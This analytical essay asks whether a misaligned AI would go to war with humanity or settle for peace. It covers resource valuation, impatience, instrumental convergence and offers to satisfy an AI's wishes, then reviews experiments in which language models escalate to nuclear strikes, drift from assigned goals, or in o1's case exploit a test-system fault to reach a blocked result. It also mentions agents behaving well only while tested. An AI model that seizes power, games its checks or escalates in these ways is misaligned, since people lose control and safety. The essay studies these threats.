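Fighting can be a bad choice even for an AI whose goals can never be fully satisfied, if each additional resource is worth less to it than the last. Suppose an AI can either keep 1 per cent of all resources in peace or fight for all of them and be left with nothing if it loses. How likely it must be to win for fighting to be worthwhile depends on how the value of resources grows with the amount R, where R = 1 means all resources.

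| How the AI values resources | It fights if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount: R | 1% |
| With diminishing returns: √R | 10% |
| With steeply diminishing returns: R / (R + 0.001) | 91% |
| Satiable: nothing beyond 1 per cent adds any value | No chance is high enough |

An AI that gets steeply diminishing returns from resources still gains something from having more, so it would take them if there were no risk. When it has to risk what it already has, it behaves almost like an AI that already has all it wants.

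Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best one. Such an agent wants power mainly to avoid a few terrible outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent wants power to make its few favourite outcomes more likely. An easy-to-please AI might live peacefully with humans as long as it didn't expect them to cause one of those terrible outcomes, for instance by shutting it down.

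*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers act on this by finding out which of an AI's unintended wishes are easy to grant, and granting them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The main example is an AI that wants a high score from whoever grades its work. In one scenario, the AI would not give up a guaranteed full score for any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of scoring zero. Developers could give it a nearly full score after every task, with a small bonus for good work. It would then try to take over only if it was more confident of succeeding than of the developers keeping their word.

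The essay also explains how this could fail. The AI may not trust developers who can alter what it believes. If 90 per cent of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 per cent is a wish for power, satisfying the 90 per cent may leave it acting mainly on the wish for power, though it would still be afraid of getting caught. Finding out what an AI wants is also difult. The essay reports a test of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a 50-dollar donation to charity, plus 5 dollars for completing the task. The proposal is for AIs that can't yet plausibly overpower their developers, so it might prevent a war but would be less useful for ending one.

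### Impatience and goals with limits

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. The AI has no reason to gather resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk. Greenblatt noted that impatience also makes a takeover less attractive.

Suppose an AI can either have 10 per cent of all resources every year in peace, or fight for five years, get nothing in the meantime, and then have a 90 per cent chance of owning everything. If the AI is fairly patient and values each year 1 per cent less than the one before, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 86 per cent of what owning everything from today would be worth, while peace is worth 10 per cent. If it values each year half as much as the one before, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, and it accepts the peace.

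The impatient AI would also be less afraid that survivors might build a rival. It would give a loss ten years away only about a thousandth of the weight of the same loss today, so L in the monthly stopping rule would be small. The commitment problem would be less severe on the AI's side, because it would care little about what humans might do once they were stronger. But the prospect of punishment in ten years would hardly deter it from breaking its own promises. A deal would have to benefit the AI immediately and keep benefiting it, since a promised share of the distant future would be worth almost nothing to it. Impatience would also not protect humans from an AI that could win in an afternoon.

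A goal limited to one place might not protect people elsewhere. An AI that cared only about Mars might still want Earth's metal and factories to get there. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent strips resources from the regions it doesn't care about. People's safety depends more on how much the AI needs for its goal, and whether it can get that without taking it from them.

### Whether most goals favour seeking power

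Several philosophers doubt that capable planners have as strong a default reason to seek power as Carlsmith claimed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Gallow points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail.

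Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some kinds of action than chance alone would suggest. He finds that she leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to protect her own survival or acquire resources. Her tendency to leave less to chance could count for or against a war with humans, because a war is a gamble but a world without humans might be more predictable.

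Tarsney defends part of the default. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions if it keeps every option the other offers and adds new ones. Most real choices open some options and close others, so the result often doesn't apply. But near-absolute power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by seeking it. In a world where nobody can come close to absolute power, the theory predicts much less.

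A superintelligence at war with humans might well have a chance at near-absolute power. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. However, he and Gallow both represent ignorance about an AI by assuming its goals are random, and developers don't pick goals at random. Sharadin raises another difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that an argument that power helps with most goals needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. One possible account is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved.

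### Scruples and a dislike of conflict

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He would like more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to start a war over it. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AIs will want power so much, or care about humans so little, that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

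Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also argue, in *Philosophy of AI*, that states seek power but don't destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people in other states. States also spare each other because their competitors can retaliate, so the comparison is less reassuring if the AI is much stronger than humans.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. The answer shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humans would gain nothing by announcing this.

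A dislike of conflict could stop an AI that has nothing to fear from survivors but fail to stop one that fears a rival. In the earlier example of the monthly rule, another month of war was worth 2 to the first AI and 10 to the second, and direct losses were 1 a month. If each AI also dislikes fighting enough to count it as a further loss of 5 a month, its total loss is 6. The first AI then stops, even if it has no better use for its forces, and the second fights on.

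An absolute refusal to fight would hold in both cases. Tarsney allows that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power that no gain could outweigh, but if we know nothing about its goals, an attraction to power is just as likely. Developers can try to train such an aversion into an AI, but they would have to be careful about what it learned to dislike. An AI that hated fighting but didn't mind ruling could avoid a war by disarming people before they noticed.

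### Easygoing AIs and their successors

Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, its competitors would keep building AIs. Companies want AIs that can solve hard problems, and training for that tends to reward persistence.

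Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model found another weakness in the test system, used it to start the program, and obtained the secret it was meant to steal. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn although it has nothing like human passion.

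Both examples show persistence at an assigned task, but Stockfish doesn't look for another opponent when the game is over. A company would replace an AI that was lazy at its tasks, but it might be delighted with one that worked hard at them and wanted nothing once they were done. Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to make an AI like that if it were also able to cure cancer or ageing, because it would have to keep finding ways around obstacles. He also warns against judging ambition from ordinary behaviour, because most people who seem to have no wish to rule the world have never had the chance, and neither have today's AIs.

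Satisfying an AI's wishes might also make it lazier. An AI that gets nearly full marks whether or not it succeeds might give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* concedes that developers might then withhold more of what the AI wants, or drop the arrangement. Competition between companies would make this more tempting.

Even if developers kept a contented AI, it might build a less contented successor. An AI that accepts any good-enough plan, instead of looking for the best one, could create a second AI that pursues the same goal as hard as possible. That plan would be good enough, and it might take less effort than if the first AI did the work itself. The first AI could also rewrite its own code to pursue the goal harder.

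An easily satisfied AI could build an ambitious successor, but being easily satisfied wouldn't be enough to make it do so. It would also accept plans that involved no successor, so its decision would depend on how it chose among acceptable plans. If it only wanted to save effort, it might prefer to delegate. If it wanted to avoid risk, it would have to consider that the successor might misunderstand the goal and seize everything the first AI had. Human developers face the same danger with their own AIs, and some build ambitious AIs anyway.

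### Mutual benefit between unequal parties

Peace between very unequal parties is common in nature. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone, although they could eat them. Humans ignore most plankton, and they protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops. An optimist might expect an AI to have similar reasons to cooperate with people, or to ignore them.

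Yudkowsky illustrates the gains from trade with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

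The calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields at little risk, trade would be the worse option. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who reached the Americas, where the land could be worth more to them than trade with the people living on it.

The animals that live safely beside stronger ones are likewise useful or out of the way. Farmers protect bees because they have no cheaper way to pollinate their crops. A list of peaceful neighbours also leaves out the species that humans have wiped out, much as a list of imperial withdrawals leaves out the conquests that succeeded. Greater ability could make it easier for an AI to avoid people, cooperate with them or remove them, so we can't tell from its ability alone which it would choose.

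An AI could also have a reason to spare humans if it might later meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built. They might offer it something in exchange for living humans, or distrust it if it had killed its makers. If sparing people takes very few resources, even a small chance of such a meeting might justify it. However, the AI might think that stored records of people would do just as well. It might also find that faking evidence of having treated humans kindly takes fewer resources than sparing them.

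### What slight concern would buy

Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Even so, an AI with very slight concern for humans might not spare them, depending on how it weighs them against its other aims.

An AI might divide its resources much as a household divides its budget. Let x be what it uses for its other aims, y what it uses for humans, and w the small weight it gives them. If returns diminish on both sides, it might choose x and y to make this sum as large as possible:

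(1 − w) × log x + w × log y

The AI does best by giving humans exactly the share w, however rich it becomes. If w were one millionth, humans would get a thousand times the billionth they need.

Or the AI might want as much as possible of

x + w × y

In this case, a unit of resources is worth w if used for humans and 1 if used elsewhere. As long as w is below 1, humans get nothing, whether w is one millionth or nine tenths. Similarly, someone who likes tea slightly more than coffee, and never tires of it, drinks tea every day.

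People who expect slight concern to be enough think an AI might behave more like the household, since many humans do and AIs learn from human writing. Critics reply that this evidence comes from a single species, and that a very capable AI might compare every use of its resources more strictly. Nobody has observed an AI making such a choice with real power over the result.

Even an AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor concerns might not spend any of it on humans. If Arnault, the billionaire in Yudkowsky's comparison, gave away 77 dollars at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible recipients than that. An AI trained on human writing would not choose at random, so humans are more likely to be chosen than most things. But it might care about humans in a way that they would hate. People who liked having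 wolves around eventually bred dogs, and an AI that liked having humans around might change them just as much.

### Whether goals could change during a long war

If agents protect their goals, as Bostrom argued, an AI that went to war for some goal would still have that goal fifty years later. Gallow's results support this to a degree, since Sia tends to preserve her desires even when they are random. But he also gives an example in which she can't do what she wants without changing her desires. She wants only to press the left of two buttons, but pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead.

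Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that reason doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It is irrational to have a goal and not take the means to it. But an agent that gives up a goal no longer has a reason to take those means, so it never fails to do what its current goals require by giving the goal up.

If they are right, an AI could change its goals during a war without being irrational, but that doesn't make such a change likely. An AI that chooses its actions by their expected effect on its present goal will usually keep that goal, because it will expect to achieve less of it after giving it up.

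An AI's goals might also change without the AI choosing this. If it kept training on what it learned in the war, the balance between its goals could shift, and copies fighting in different places could end up wanting different things. Researchers have observed some drift in the goals of current models, though a more capable AI might guard against it better. Drift might not make peace more likely, since an AI that began fighting to protect its power stations could come to value victory for its own sake, as governments do when they make a war a matter of national honour.

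An AI might even change its own goals to end the war. Humans would be more willing to accept a settlement if the AI had removed its desire to control them. If humans could inspect the AI and confirm the change, giving up that desire could be the best way for the AI to secure its other goals.

### When one AI stops and others do not

An AI that gave up fighting could withdraw its own machines and those of any copies that shared its decision. But it might be unable to stop an AI with different goals. Many people work to protect chimpanzees, but they are still endangered because other people want their forests. Humans could face the same problem if some AIs cared about them and others only wanted the space.

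Yudkowsky thinks ordinary competition will not produce a varied group of superintelligences that are all easygoing. If ten AIs each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being content to leave humans alone, the chance that all ten would be content is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. AIs built in similar ways would be more likely to turn out alike, whether content or dangerous.

A single ambitious AI might not get its way, though. If there are several powerful AIs, none may have a good chance at absolute power, and Tarsney expects pursuing power to be very risky. The contented AIs would have something to lose, so they might join forces against an ambitious one, which could make humans safer. But these AIs would be protecting their own possessions, and they might let the ambitious AI have Earth if that were the easiest way to keep the peace.

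## How current AI models behave in costly or losing contests: experiments

Researchers have put current language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into simulated wars, failing investments and long tasks, and recorded when they backed down. The researchers set the models' goals, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about how a much more capable AI would behave when fighting for goals of its own.

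### A nuclear crisis in which nobody conceded

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced what they would do. They then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

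The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Eight of these were concessions, the smallest of them a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of the eight in any game, though losing models sometimes fought less violently for a while. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. In all but one game, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

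Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation, whatever it saved them. Some of their private notes fit the second explanation. In a game that Claude played against itself, one of the two leaders wrote on the fifth turn that if it backed down now, every rival in the world would see that pressure worked. It then ordered a series of nuclear strikes. American officials made a similar argument for staying in Vietnam. But the game's instructions had already stated that backing down would bring the declining power challenges everywhere, so the model may just have been repeating them.

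The scoring is a third possible explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A player that conceded while its opponent fought on therefore lost ground. It got little in return, because no game could end in a negotiated settlement. Combat also destroyed roughly 23 per cent of conventional forces in a turn when both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, but such losses affected the result only if they later led to a loss of territory. In the terms of the inequality, the players had a large stake, hardly any cost that mattered for its own sake and no outside option.

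The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have conceded more often. It was also small, and the developers have since released newer models.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six open-ended games (counting the one against itself) and in every game with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

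In one deadline game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15. It wrote that it would have no later turn to recover and would certainly lose unless it used a nuclear weapon. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

A losing player without a deadline can hold back and hope that its position improves. On the last turn, holding back means certain defeat, so a player that cares only about winning should take even a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of success. An AI that expected humans to shut it down on Friday might reason the same way, while one that expected no set shutdown date could wait.

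Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario the leader faced imprisonment or execution, and in another the enemy seemed about to launch a nuclear attack, so the higher stakes could also explain why GPT-5.2 became more aggressive. But he notes that it held back in earlier rounds of the nuclear attack scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered.

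GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, even with a deadline. It reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's nuclear move with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game.

When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, the two sides kept up their dispute for all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear warnings. Neither made a concession, although one was slowly losing territory. An AI with similar restraint might keep a war going at a low level for a long time instead of giving it up.

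After one player used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. The scoring may explain this better than the models' willingness to take risks, since a player that de-escalated could lose territory.

### Accepting defeat in Japanese

Some models will let themselves lose, depending on the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a board game. Each model advised the only side with nuclear weapons and was told that side's leaders expected to win. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent varied which side was ahead and the language of the prompt, and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often five of the models launched.

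| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

In the two columns for the losing side, a model that did not launch was certain to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose not to launch in nine of ten English runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the same choice in more than half of its Japanese runs. In one of those runs, Opus wrote that a nation that chose genocide to win did not deserve victory. It still recommended the heaviest conventional attack available, so it had not given up the war.

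GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when it would have won without launching. In Payne's open-ended games, the same model had been so passive that it lost every game. Labels such as "peaceful" or "warlike" evidently don't describe a model across different games.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent. It launched in 37 per cent when the prompt was still in English but told it to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the memory of the bombings, may lead the models to think about victims. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided.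 Because these choices change so easily, they are poor evidence of how much a model values victory.

### Throwing good money after bad

Governments may also continue a losing war because of what they have already spent on it. Psychologists call further investment in a failing choice "escalation of commitment." In a classic experiment, people were most likely to do this when they had made the failing choice themselves. AI models might pick up the habit from human writing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of the models.

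Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted the classic experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, in 6,500 trials. Acting alone as a finance executive, the model invested 10 million dollars in one of two company divisions and later divided another 20 million between them. On average, it gave the division it had first chosen 14.41 million if that division had done well, but only 4.65 million if it had done badly. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the model gave a failing division slightly more, 5.18 million. So it supported its own bad choices slightly less than someone else's, whereas people tend to defend their own.

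In a second study the model advised a vice-president who wanted either to keep investing in the same division or to switch to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model supported escalation:

| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Reported support for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep investing | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Keep investing | 0% |
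| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

The advisory study concludes that the model weighed costs and benefits rationally and escalated very little, but its figures fit that conclusion poorly. In 492 of the 520 cases counted as support for escalation, the vice-president wanted to switch. The last column may instead show how often the model agreed with the plan, but then it agreed to leave a failing division in only 12.6 per cent of cases and a successful one in 85.8 per cent, which is hardly rational either. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would tell a government to cut its losses.

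In the third study, two AI agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When they decided as equals, 99.2 per cent of the pairs escalated. When one decided and the other only advised, 46.2 per cent did. This could matter for an AI made of many copies, because the copies might talk each other into continuing a war that a single copy would have stopped. But the results for the pairs contain an error too. The paper lists the average shares of money that went to the consumer division as 0.462 and 0.992, which are the same figures as the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 0.73 across all pairs, but the paper reports an overall average of 0.487. Other researchers would need to repeat the study before anyone relied on it.

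In the fourth study, the model played a vice-president with a personal stake in a failing division. He had championed it for over two decades, was going through a divorce and had to pay for a child's education. On average, the model gave the division 68.95 per cent of a 50-million-dollar budget. However, the character's stock options were tied to the division, so he could have had a selfish reason to support it, much as settlers had their own reasons to keep a colony. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with the same story without the personal stake, so they can't separate self-interest from attachment to a past decision.

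*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), by contrast, found little or no escalation in gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. The effect of past spending was zero in nine of the twelve conditions tested and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models seldom choose goals as people do, which is a reason to be careful about predicting an AI's persistence from human history.

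Models can nevertheless write like gamblers chasing their losses. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that all six models tested used more loss-chasing language in slot-machine games when their instructions gave them a goal. After a loss, models tended to treat their reduced balance as a new starting point and use it to justify a bolder choice. The study counted such language in what the models wrote, which may not match how they bet.

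An AI that ignored past spending would have one less reason to continue a war, but it would still have to notice that the war was going badly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a wrong suggestion at the start would mislead models that search for information. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. An AI that stuck to its first impression could misjudge a war for as long as the Politburo did, even if nobody sent it false reports.

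### Keeping a goal, changing it and knowing when to stop

Researchers have also tested whether agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, stick to the goal they were given. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of such "goal drift", found that all the agents it tested strayed further from their goals over long runs and under pressure. One cause was that they increasingly repeated patterns from earlier in the run.

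*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a stock-trading simulation. Each agent had to maximize a fund's profits while messages urged it to reduce emissions instead. For a fully invested fund, the drift score is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal, so an agent with $20 million of its $100 million in such stocks scores 0.2. The newer models' scores stayed close to zero for 30 steps.

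They did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. An AI that inherited a war might also keep fighting partly because its records showed its predecessor fighting.

In another version, the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then maximize profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund until ten steps after the goal changed, when one of several newer models took over. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks. But they didn't sell the environmental stocks the fund already held, although their instructions covered those too. An AI could similarly decide that a war no longer served its goals and still leave its machines deployed.

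Some models also kept pursuing their original goal after Menon and colleagues replaced it in the instructions partway through. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, but a version that reasons at length before answering switched to the new goal.

These agents either kept or lost an assigned goal. Deciding to abandon a task is a different skill, and it doesn't seem to come with being good at finishing tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and leave the other alone. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks to carry out than on those to leave alone.

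*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave 12 models an explicit option to quit in 144 high-risk scenarios, and concluded that quitting at the right moment could make agents safer without making them much less useful. But that is quitting because a task looks dangerous. An AI that lost interest in a war would instead have to quit because it had found something better to do.

### What role-play can show

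Role-play is better evidence of models' capabilities than of their goals. The models Payne tested bluffed, predicted their opponents' moves and built reputations that they later exploited. A model that can do this for a fictional leader might be able to do it for itself if it had a reason to.

One objection is that the models were just acting out the Cold War from the books they were trained on. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles and used nuclear weapons much more readily than real Cold War leaders did. This is a good argument that the models weren't just repeating the history in those books. But they could still have been playing a role, each in its own way, without wanting a war.

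A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of its goals either. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing an action, so the reasons they gave are less likely to have been invented afterwards. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it.

Models may also behave differently when they think a decision is real. Several of the models Touchent tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch a nuclear strike, but made the decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. The game could therefore make models look more dangerous than they are, or make a dangerous model look safe if it recognised the test and behaved well until it was over.

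The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real company, so their behaviour is more direct evidence that AI systems will go to great lengths for an assigned task. But the episode did not test whether they would stop if the attack began to require many more resources or a better option appeared.

A closer test would give an agent a long task, limited computing time, and an obstacle that used up that time. The agent could switch to a second task at any point without this counting as a defeat. Researchers could vary the difficulty of the obstacle and the value of each task, and measure when the agent gave up the first task. But the agent would still be pursuing a goal that researchers had given it, and an AI might hold on to a goal of its own for longer.
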